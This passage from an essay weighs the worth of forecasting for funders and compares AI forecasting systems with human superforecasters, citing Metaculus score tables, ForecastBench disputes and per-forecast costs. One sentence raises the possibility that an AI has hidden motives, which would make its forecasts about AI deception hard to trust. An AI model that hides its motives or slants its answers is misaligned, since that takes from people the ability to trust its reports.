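Some defenders of forecasting think the process matters more than the accuracy of the forecasts. A Founders Pledge employee who is also a superforecaster doubted that any important institution would respond differently to 63% and 65%. When he investigated a grant for forecasting at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed valued the process more than the numbers, because it brought out disagreements and broke arguments into parts. The Swift Centre's director thinks forecasting helps most when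 two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. That discovery could improve a decision even if neither estimate is very accurate. But he also reports that most officials he asked about the large forecasting reports had no time to read them.

The critic is right that $100 million should have produced more public evidence than this. His conclusion that funders should stop is too broad, because some forecasting takes very little time. An organizer of AI Digest's annual survey spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and estimated that others spent 20 to 60 hours in total. The survey is meant to show how fast AI is moving relative to expectations and who predicts it well, not to guide decisions directly. Despite the short time involved, the organizer called running it again a borderline choice.

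### AI forecasters as outside scorers

AI could make more of this work cheap. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The table shows the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
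|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its comparison is less direct, because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says that AI hasn't equaled superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. Another critique, *The copier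 line*, found that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters did worse than the market prices they saw with the questions, and that none demonstrably beat those prices. Copying the price would therefore have been a good strategy, but a new question about a catastrophe may have no price to copy.

AI forecasts are cheaper than human ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking an AI system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The FutureSearch system gave a 7% chance, a second company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

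At $8 per forecast, it would cost a funder $22,800 to get outside forecasts for all 2,850 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff had made by March 2022. The funder would have to get each forecast when staff made the prediction, because a later AI might already know the outcome. Comparing staff forecasts with an AI's would also reduce the advantage of choosing easy questions. If an AI also said 95% on Gina's easy questions, her good score would no longer look impressive. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already shows forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side, with the AI systems' reasoning.

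AI can also help decide which forecasts came true, as it did for Ajeya Cotra in *Hurtling through 2026*. Rosenberg expects policy researchers to be able to give AI confidential documents, which could solve one of the problems Prieto saw with outside judges. He also expects AI to produce huge numbers of conditional forecasts, which could help people find the questions they really disagree on.

Cheaper AI forecasts won't make a researcher submit a belief about AI deception for scoring, but they make it easier for an opponent to write a question that tests the belief and get an independent answer. They help much less with undated warnings. An AI can estimate the probability of extinction, but its track record, like a superforecaster's, comes mostly from questions that resolve within months. Its answers about whether AI has hidden motives are also harder to trust, since its own motives are part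 of the dispute.

AI forecasting doesn't remove information hazards either. A detailed explanation of how to make a pathogen is just as dangerous if an AI wrote it, and AI could make such explanations much easier to get. Developers would have to stop their systems from giving dangerous details as reasons for a forecast, so readers would again see a number they couldn't check.

People can also ignore an AI's forecast as easily as a human's. Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. They put it at 1% and 2.2%. His movement had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided that this was probably not the kind of question AI forecasts well, and didn't give up on the treaty. He may be right, and a small chance of success can still justify the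 effort if enough is at stake. But he admitted that he had rejected the AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.
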